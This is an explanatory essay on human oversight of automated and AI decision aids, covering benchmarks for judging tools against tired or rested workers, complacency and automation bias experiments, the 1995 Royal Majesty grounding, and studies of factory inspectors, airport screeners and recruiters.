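An economist would probably compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money and effort, which might be another doctor, a second reader or a longer rest before the night shift. Similarly, drug trials often compare a new drug with the best existing treatment instead of with nothing.

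Near-perfection is the strictest standard. Aircraft certification requires something close to it for systems whose failure would bring down the aeroplane. People also apply it informally to AI when they treat a single shocking mistake as proof that a tool is unfit for use. It is hard to defend for advisory software, because a person may still catch the mistake, and because waiting for a near-perfect tool means accepting the present rate of human error.

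Suppose a rested reader misses 10% of the tumours on a set of scans, a tired reader misses 15%, and a tired reader with an AI tool misses 12%. False alarms are equally common in all three cases. Tired readers on the night shift handle a fifth of all scans, so the average miss rate without the tool is 11%.

| Standard for the night shift | Tumours missed per 1,000 | Does the tired reader with the tool (120 missed) meet it? |
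|---|---|---|
| Working baseline | 150 | Yes |
| Average worker, all shifts | 110 | No |
| Rested-operator benchmark | 100 | No |
| Best alternative, if a rested colleague is available | 100 | No |
| Best alternative, if nobody else can read the scan | 1,000 | Yes |
| Near-perfection, set here at 1% | 10 | No |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise that its tool cuts missed tumours by 20%. A critic can also correctly point out that, even with the tool, a patient scanned at night is 20% more likely to have a tumour missed than one whose reader is rested. The tool prevents 30 of the 50 extra misses caused by fatigue.

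These figures don't cover what happens when the hospital also gives the tool to its day staff. If rested readers become a little complacent and go from missing 10% to missing 11%, the overall miss rate rises from 11% to 11.2%, even though the tool helped every tired reader. Tests at a single time of day can't detect this. In endoscopy, too, doctors' detection rates can change over a working day.

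### What would happen without the tool?

A natural way to choose among these standards is to ask who would read the scan if the hospital didn't use the tool. If a tired reader would, the relevant comparison is 15%, and the tool is an improvement. At a hospital where the scan would go to a rested reader, the comparison is 10%, and the same tool makes things worse.

The employer largely decides what the alternative to the tool is. A hospital that keeps its doctors on 24-hour shifts can truthfully say that a tired doctor is the only realistic comparison tonight, but the hospital chose that roster. Comparing the tool with tired doctors rewards the hospital for understaffing, because any tool will look better the more exhausted the doctors are. It may also remove the pressure to hire.

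A hospital that can't find another reader before next year should use the tool in the meantime, provided that it doesn't make other shifts worse. Refusing it would mean missing 30 more tumours in every 1,000, and patients would suffer for a staffing decision that the employer made. But beating the tired baseline shows only that using the tool on that shift is better than not using it. It doesn't show that the night service is good enough, so the hospital should still have to meet the rested benchmark or explain why it can't.

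The explanation should include costs. In Boston, making interns less tired took one extra doctor for every three. ROSTERS shows the risk of shortening shifts without enough extra staff, so shorter shifts are a serious alternative only if someone pays for that staff. If the tool costs a tenth as much as the extra doctor, the hospital may be able to spend the difference on something that saves more lives, but if the costs are similar, it is hard to see why the patient should accept the extra 20 misses.

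Another alternative is to wait. A scan for a suspected stroke can't be delayed, but many others can, and a rested radiologist at 9 a.m. may be a better choice than a tired one with software at 4 a.m. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise advise air ambulance operators to reschedule non-urgent flights that would fall between 2 and 6 a.m.

Some clinics have too few doctors for a specialist to see every patient who needs one, so the alternative to a tool is a health worker on their own. Suppose that the health worker misses 30% of serious cases alone and 20% with the tool, while a rested specialist would miss 10%. Using the rested specialist as the benchmark would harm patients here, because it would keep the tool out of the clinic and leave the miss rate at 30% when no specialist is available to lower it.

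Even so, a health ministry that says no expert is available might have been able to train more specialists or connect the clinic to one by video, and a cheap tool may make it less inclined to do either. This is the staffing problem on a larger scale, though a ministry short of money may have no quick remedy. The sensible response is probably to allow the tool based on how it compares with the working baseline, and to publish the gap between its results and the specialist's so that the lower standard doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

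### Errors shared by thousands of users

People usually apply all five standards by comparing average error rates, but averages don't show an important difference between people and software. Tired doctors make at least somewhat different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a program has the same blind spots.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual kind of tumour. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of missing it, about 100 patients will go undiagnosed, and almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose the readers all follow the same software, which has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise that tumour. The expected number of missed cases is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

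Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two readers each miss 10% of tumours independently, both will miss a given tumour only 1% of the time. If both rely on the same software, that figure could be as high as 10%. Human errors are never fully independent, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see and most people are sleepy at four in the morning. But software adds a new reason for readers in different hospitals to fail on the same case.

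A developer who finds a shared flaw in the software can correct it everywhere with one update, which no one can do for 1,000 exhausted doctors, but someone has to find the flaw first. If the unusual tumour accounts for one case in 200, a tool that caused readers to miss every one would raise a 12% miss rate only to about 12.4%, and few hospitals would notice. Patients with that tumour would be far worse off than under a tired doctor working alone, even though the tool still beat the working baseline by a comfortable margin overall. A fair comparison therefore needs separate results for different kinds of case and patient, and a tool used in thousands of places needs a larger margin over the human than one used in a single ward.

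The people who bear the risk seldom choose the standard. The hospital saves the cost of another reader, and the patient who arrives at night faces the 12% risk instead of the 10%, usually without knowing there was a choice. The doctors are at risk too. Daitch and colleagues describe a study of first-year doctors in which limits on shift length were associated with 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments. An employer who compares software with rest only by counting missed tumours will undervalue rest, because the software doesn't make the doctor's drive home safer.

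## Flight simulators and a ship's grounding: how complacency and automation bias arise

Being well rested doesn't stop people from missing a machine's mistakes. In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpit automation found that volunteers and professional pilots overlooked faults that the instruments in front of them plainly showed. In 1995, a ship's officer who had slept about nine hours let an autopilot take a cruise ship onto a sandbank in clear weather, because the electronic map showed the ship 17 nautical miles from its true position.

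### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) set out the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mostly about industrial plants. Engineers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. That leaves the operator with whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a computer requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of monitoring the computer, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary running does. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by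 hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator taking over in an emergency doesn't have time to do so.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation. The people then watching automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would never have that practice. (Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.)

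Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That conclusion is too strong for much decision support, because the person often has information the software lacks, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient.

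Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, giving them simulator practice, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise on the real system.

### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first experimental evidence that automation makes people complacent. Their volunteers used a simplified flight simulator and had to keep a drifting marker on target, manage the fuel in several tanks, and watch the engine gauges. An automated system detected and corrected some engine malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

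For some volunteers, the system caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. Volunteers whose system varied caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose system stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

This comparison is between laboratory participants who used a system of constant reliability and those who used one whose reliability varied. The varying system's average reliability fell between those of the two constant systems, so failure rates alone can't explain the gap between the groups. A more likely explanation is that people kept watching the varying system because they never settled on how far to trust it.

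When Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. In the experiment, even the better system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so the volunteers had plenty to find. The experiment shows that competing tasks can cause people to miss failures, but it doesn't rule out boredom as a separate cause, and boredom may matter more with equipment that fails once a year.

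### Trusting the aid over the instruments

The automated system in that experiment did part of the job itself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied something closer to decision support in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They put 80 students through a simulated flight task and gave half of them a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The other half had only the instruments, which were always right. The aid was right about 88% of the time.

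Students using the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. The gauges displayed the information they needed to avoid all of these errors.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a report on the experiment in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. However, *Automation*, a paper comparing performance on identical events with and without an aid, found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. The comparison also helps to rule out general carelessness as the cause of the omission errors, since people without the aid noticed the events.

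The size of the harm also depends on how easy the task was. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students working alone missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so software could prevent many errors. In the flight task, students working alone missed only 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce. An aid could barely lower that rate but could easily raise it. To judge whether an aid is worth having, a designer should first measure how often people miss the problem without one.

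Professional pilots also acted on a false computer warning, although they don't share the lack of flying knowledge that might make students trust a computer. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers, with a colleague, tested pilots of highly automated airliners in a simulator. The warning system indicated an engine fire, but the other engine instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who received the false warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said that they would not shut down an engine on such a warning alone, but would reduce it to idle.

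Idling the engine would have given the pilots time to check whether the fire was real, and they thought it the better response. Shutting it down was still understandable, since ignoring a real fire could be fatal and an airliner can fly with one engine out.

Pilots describing their decisions also tended to remember seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there. This makes it hard to learn about automation bias by asking people, because a pilot may sincerely remember confirming a warning without having done so.

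Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they went back through the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots also describe themselves as accountable. The study gives employers little reason to expect that reminding staff of their responsibility will change how they check.

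### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review of the experiments, combined complacency and automation bias in one model based on attention.

Complacency begins with workload, because a person with several tasks can't attend to all of them at once. Checking a machine that has been reliable rarely turns up anything, while working on a task the person controls, such as keeping the marker on target, has an immediate effect. Attention therefore shifts towards the manual tasks, often without a deliberate decision.

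While the machine works, checking it less has no bad consequences, so each uneventful hour makes the next check seem less necessary. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". It can continue until the machine fails, when the person tends to miss a silent failure (an omission error) or follow a wrong instruction (a commission error). Trust then drops sharply and recovers slowly, and meanwhile the person may check more than necessary or reject good advice.

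According to the model, the system whose reliability varied kept people alert in the 1993 experiment because its bad periods regularly reminded them that it could fail. This is a problem for manufacturers, because making a system more reliable lengthens the time between reminders and may leave people less prepared when it does fail.

Some people in the experiments made commission errors even after looking at the evidence that contradicted the aid. They either discounted it or failed to take it in, so a rule that makes people open the relevant screen would prevent only some of these errors.

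In one experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups became complacent. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When it failed to predict one, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

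The review also gave a pessimistic view of training, but the evidence is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews, under different instructions. Training that specifically covered automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Under the model, this may be because a trained person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to react to when the automation fails silently.

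Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. Like two readers who rely on the same software, two crew members who trust the same display may not provide two independent checks.

Some researchers now see the same problem in people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. That resembles the multi-task condition in which the 1993 volunteers did badly. Users who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

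Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on older research on automation and early studies of agents, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. But supervising an agent may be harder than watching gauges in one respect. Agents can produce text faster than anyone can read it, so even a person who never became complacent would fall behind.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Laboratory volunteers know that nobody will drown if they miss a fault, so the account is worth checking against real work. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*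 (1997).

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. These estimates did not account for wind or current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR". It was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch was unlikely to hear or see it. The receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected one.

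The autopilot kept using the false positions. The GPS receiver marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The manufacturer expected a receiver without a satellite fix to send blank fields or stop transmitting.

As a check, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 m. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the check was no longer independent, because both calculations relied on the same speed and heading data. The two positions agreed almost perfectly while both were wrong.

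The error lasted about 33 and a half hours. (The NTSB says more than 34, which is closer to the length of the whole voyage.) Officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver. As Bainbridge had warned, they copied the numbers without checking them, even though the display also showed "SOL" and "DR".

They had several other ways to find out where they were:

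| Time | Independent cue | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | A second receiver, Loran-C, used radio stations on land | Plotted the GPS positions |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appeared on radar, but glare hid it from view | The chief officer took it for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
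| About 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, giving a position far west of the lane | Nobody acted on the call |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy in the lane did not appear | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The ship grounded at 22:25. The officers could also have used the depth sounder, but its alarm was still on the harbour setting, which in effect turned it off. On the usual setting, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

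Some of this was bad luck. The buoy on the radar was probably one that marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lane, and it appeared when and where the chief officer expected the entrance buoy. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded to the radio call, which conveyed no urgency and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be. The response to the red lights is harder to excuse, because they were on radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the lane can't normally see. The second officer also had his radar set to a range of 6 miles, and switching to 12 would have shown him the island.

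Much of this fits the laboratory findings. The GPS had worked well for more than three years. Its brief lapses usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers learned to rely on the alarm instead of watching the receiver. The map display also affected how they interpreted what they saw. The chief officer felt no need to identify the buoy by eye because the map showed the ship on course, and the second officer gave the same reason for reporting a buoy he had not seen. Relying on the map in this way is automation bias, although misinforming the captain is a separate failing.

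The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap by then should have been around 14 miles. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C receiver and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have remembered a check he expected to have made, as the pilots in the simulator remembered cues, but we can't tell from his testimony.

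The accident fits the model least well on workload. The sea was calm, visibility was at least 10 miles, and the officers don't seem to have been handling several demanding tasks at once. In the 1993 experiment, people with a similarly light workload caught nearly every failure. The grounding looks more like Bainbridge's problem of watching a display on which nothing happens. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. A light workload therefore doesn't guarantee good checking when failures are very rare.

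The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment in explaining the officers' behaviour, so its explanation isn't independent support for the theory. The ship's records and the lookouts' testimony are better evidence, but they come from a single accident, and ships whose officers noticed a loose cable in time have no accident reports to compare it with.

The case shows that rest was not enough. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one, and the investigators ruled out fatigue. A manufacturer that tested this bridge equipment with rested officers and assumed they would notice a failure could have reached the wrong conclusion.

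### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Critics object that investigators use "complacency" to blame people in hindsight. After a ship runs aground, everyone knows which light mattered, but the officer on watch saw it among many others on a routine, quiet night. The explanation can also be circular when investigators say the officer missed the warning because he was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of his complacency.

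Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention among instruments, objected more precisely that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that someone was complacent, an investigator has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that.

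A simplified calculation shows what that involves. Suppose that a system fails at random λ times an hour, that each check costs *c*, and that an undetected failure does *h* worth of harm for every hour it lasts. If someone checks every *T* hours, a failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before they find it. When failures are rare:

average cost per hour = *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. It would be unfair to call someone complacent for checking a reliable machine less often, up to that interval, even if a failure went unnoticed for hours. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which isn't true of a ship. A position error of several miles may not matter in mid-ocean but can be disastrous near a shoal, so officers should check more often as they approach land.

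The officers of the Royal Majesty fell short by any plausible version of this standard. The ship drifted about half a mile an hour on average, and they expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to agree to within a mile at worst. If the drift was steady, comparing the two at the end of each four-hour watch would have shown a gap of about 1.5 miles on the first afternoon and 3.5 miles that evening, a full day before the grounding. Each comparison would have taken a minute or two. This judgement would be the same if the ship had missed the shoal. But the officers didn't break a company rule by leaving out the comparison, because the written instructions required them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes without specifying a method.

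The experiments also partly answer the charge of circularity. The 1993 researchers changed the pattern of the machine's reliability and measured a difference in how many failures people caught, rather than inferring complacency from an accident. Moray's objection remains, because volunteers with a system of constant reliability may have been right to spend more of their attention on the other two tasks. Later experimenters addressed this by working out which readings a person needed to verify an aid's diagnosis, then recording which ones people looked up. People who skip a necessary reading have checked too little, even if the aid turns out to be right.

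Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which incorporates Moray's point. They also developed a questionnaire to measure how prone individuals are to it. People probably differ, but a questionnaire score could encourage employers to look for the problem in their staff, while the large difference in the 1993 experiment came from the machine each person worked with.

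In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism by applying Bainbridge's idea of irony to human factors engineering, the field that fits equipment and work to people. They argue that its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can add to the problems they are supposed to solve. The NTSB recommended several such remedies after the grounding, including formal training, revised watchkeeping procedures and new alarms. The criticism is partly fair, since every new alarm is another device that people may come to rely on. But it's hard to see how the Royal Majesty would have been worse off with a GPS alarm that kept sounding until someone turned it off. According to the NTSB, such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

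The word used to diagnose an accident affects what people fix afterward. The cruise line let the second officer go, but a replacement with the same training would have watched the same map, with the GPS receiver still out of sight in the chart room.

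## Factory and airport inspection: a second check by machine or person

Factory inspectors and airport screeners judge one item after another, so researchers can count their errors more easily than those of a ship's officer, whose equipment may fail once in several years. Not all the results show people trusting machines too much. In the main factory experiment, workers made most of their errors by rejecting correct advice.

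### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested 48 experienced workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board.

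Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that coloured the part of the board that the AI had flagged as possibly defective. Both groups saw the same scores. The workers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
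|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong advice overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so nobody can score well by approving everything. Workers in both groups took about five seconds a board.

The AI's results imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The last row of the table is therefore based on only five photographs. Workers with only the score rejected, on average, about 13 of the AI's 195 correct judgements and accepted fewer than one of its five wrong ones, so nearly all of their errors were under-reliance. They missed five defects on average, although the AI had missed only two. With the heat map, workers rejected about three correct judgements.

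A low score doesn't show where the defect is, so a worker who scans a crowded board for five seconds and finds nothing may reasonably decide that the AI is mistaken. The heat map narrows the search to one region, which the worker can compare with the picture of the faultless board. Using the heat map doesn't seem to require much expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people online, it raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

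Workers with only the score did worse than the AI alone, while 73% of those with the heat map did better than the AI. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or hindered workers. It also didn't measure how tired they were. The workers were on site and on their normal pay, but they judged photographs in a single short session.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledged that defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, but argued that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same images. That is a fair defence of the comparison between the groups, but less so of the 96.9% figure, because workers may be worse at catching the AI's errors when defects are rare.

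Later evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heat maps followed correct advice more often but overrode wrong advice less often. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which did not involve factory work, found that visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to follow an AI only when it was right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reused a heat map from the Siemens study to examine how written explanations from a language model affect people's trust and sense of understanding, neither of which shows whether they find more defects.

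The difference may arise because a factory worker can see whether a component is missing, whereas a highlighted shadow on a chest X-ray may still be ambiguous after the radiologist has examined it.

### Threats that almost never appear

In the Siemens test, 14% of the boards had a defect, whereas real bombs are so rare at airport checkpoints that most screeners will never see one. People are more likely to miss a target when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found the effect in both trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone baggage-screening game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

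Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that US airport checkpoints failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. The rarity of such items may have contributed, but the article instead highlights that people who find one suspicious object often miss a second.

Several obvious remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when researchers showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, or made them wait before answering. Filming people improved their detection overall but left that gap unchanged.

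Many countries require airports to use a different remedy, threat image projection. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and lets managers measure each screener's performance. However, some of the images look unrealistic, so screeners may learn to recognise the fakes.

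Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, scattering them among the 250 real ones, students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any false alarms.

The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, so an airport that inserts test images less often should expect a smaller benefit. The benefit was also uneven. When students had to look for both T and O, the inserted targets mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that students inspected no more items than before but looked more readily at items that resembled the inserted target, which may explain this result. A screener who sees many inserted handguns may therefore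 get better at finding handguns without getting better at finding an unfamiliar bomb.

### When screeners ignore the alarm

Some scanners now flag possible explosives in cabin bags. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport screeners a simulated X-ray task with detection systems of varying reliability. The screeners' response depended on the share of alarms that were correct. When the system raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for hard-to-see threats.

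Conditions at a real checkpoint are much worse. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, a system with the same 20% false alarm rate would raise about 200,000 false alarms for every bomb. Alert fatigue would be hard to avoid. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of alarms are right. Requiring a search of every flagged bag, for example, would prevent screeners from dismissing a true alarm, but with this system it would mean searching a fifth of all bags.

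### Adding a second person

Another safeguard is to have two people check the same item. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, examined whether people try less hard when they know someone else is doing the same job. In two laboratory experiments, volunteers searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair.

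The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so the second check was worth having even when it was less thorough.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviewed were less favourable. In one simulated chemical plant, two people monitored an automated system at the same time. Each checked so much less than a person working alone that the pair did not check significantly more in total. In a proofreading experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

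### Why a better aid can mean a worse check

The proofreaders' behaviour makes sense once one considers what a check achieves. Suppose that an aid errs once in 1,000 items and an inspector who checks every item catches half of its errors:

time per error caught = time per check ÷ (aid's error rate × share of errors caught)

At one minute a check, an inspector would need 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to catch a single error. If the aid erred once in 100 items, each catch would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. As the aid improves, checking becomes less rewarding and attention drifts, as it did in the flight simulators.

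A better aid can improve results even if the inspector checks less carefully. Suppose an aid errs on 10 items in 1,000 and the inspector catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. If a better aid errs on 5, more errors will get through only if the inspector catches fewer than 3 of them. If the aid errs on just 1, fewer errors will get through than before even if the inspector does nothing. The risk of worse results is greatest when the aid improves only slightly but inspectors become much less careful.

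Inspectors also introduce errors. Siemens workers who had the heat map rejected 1.4% of the AI's correct advice. At that rate, the inspector in the 33-hour example would overturn about 28 correct judgements for every error caught. If all errors are equally serious, a check like theirs improves on the AI only when the AI is wrong more than about 1.4% of the time. For workers with only the score, the threshold is about 7%. The Siemens AI was wrong on 2.5% of the boards, which is why the workers with the heat map beat it and those with only the score didn't. However, rejecting a good board may do very little harm if someone tests it again before throwing it away.

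### Economic models of effort

Economists have modelled the case in which a worker decides how much effort to make. In the model by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter must judge whether a candidate is good. The AI provides a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is *a*. If good and bad candidates are equally common:

chance that the candidate is good = *s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

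When *a* is 1, the signal is useless and the chance is always 50%. As *a* rises, the chance moves closer to 0 or 1. The recruiter can follow the AI or spend effort *C* to find out the truth. Investigating is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds *C*. The table shows the results when *C* is 0.1, so the recruiter ignores any risk of error below 10%.

| AI right when used alone | Cases the recruiter investigates | Errors by the recruiter with the AI |
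|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 93.8% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 98.4% | 5% | 0.4% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 87.5% halves the number of investigations and increases errors. Further improvement reduces errors again, because the AI makes so few. The recruiter acts rationally throughout, since investigating takes the recruiter's own effort while much of the harm from errors falls on the employer.

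Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a related model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which a better AI can leave a firm worse off because people put in less effort. They suggest that a firm may sometimes benefit from letting people make the final decision, even when the AI would decide better, because people with authority have more reason to pay attention.

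### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, hired online at their usual rates. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI systems whose accuracy they roughly knew. The first 12 applications were for practice.

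| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Advice followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, but those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the worse AI made recruiters work harder, with little sign that the better one reduced their effort.

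The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a measure that also included recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the effect on time. He also points out that the instructions described the two systems differently, for example as performing "very well" or "well", so the wording may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did.

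Collins's most important observation is that recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time. The published figures imply that, in every 100 applications, they overrode about 18 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected 15% of its advice. This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which effort always reveals the truth, because the recruiters' effort often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

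Some people may reject good advice because they worry about how accepting it will look to others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports another experiment with an 85% accurate AI. About 25% of workers who had the AI's help did at least as well as the AI alone. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much they had relied on the AI.

### How much evidence comes from real work?

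Medicine has far more evidence of this kind. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI, 76 of which reported positive results. The Siemens experiment made no such comparison, because every worker had the AI. In baggage screening, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* noted in 2019 that only a few studies had examined automated aids. The chemical plant research described above used simulations, and comparable trials in working plants, control rooms and maintenance are hard to find.

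Short experiments also leave out some of the pressures of a real job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting an AI's output quickly. An inspector who has to meet a daily quota for a year may behave quite differently from one in a 35-minute study.

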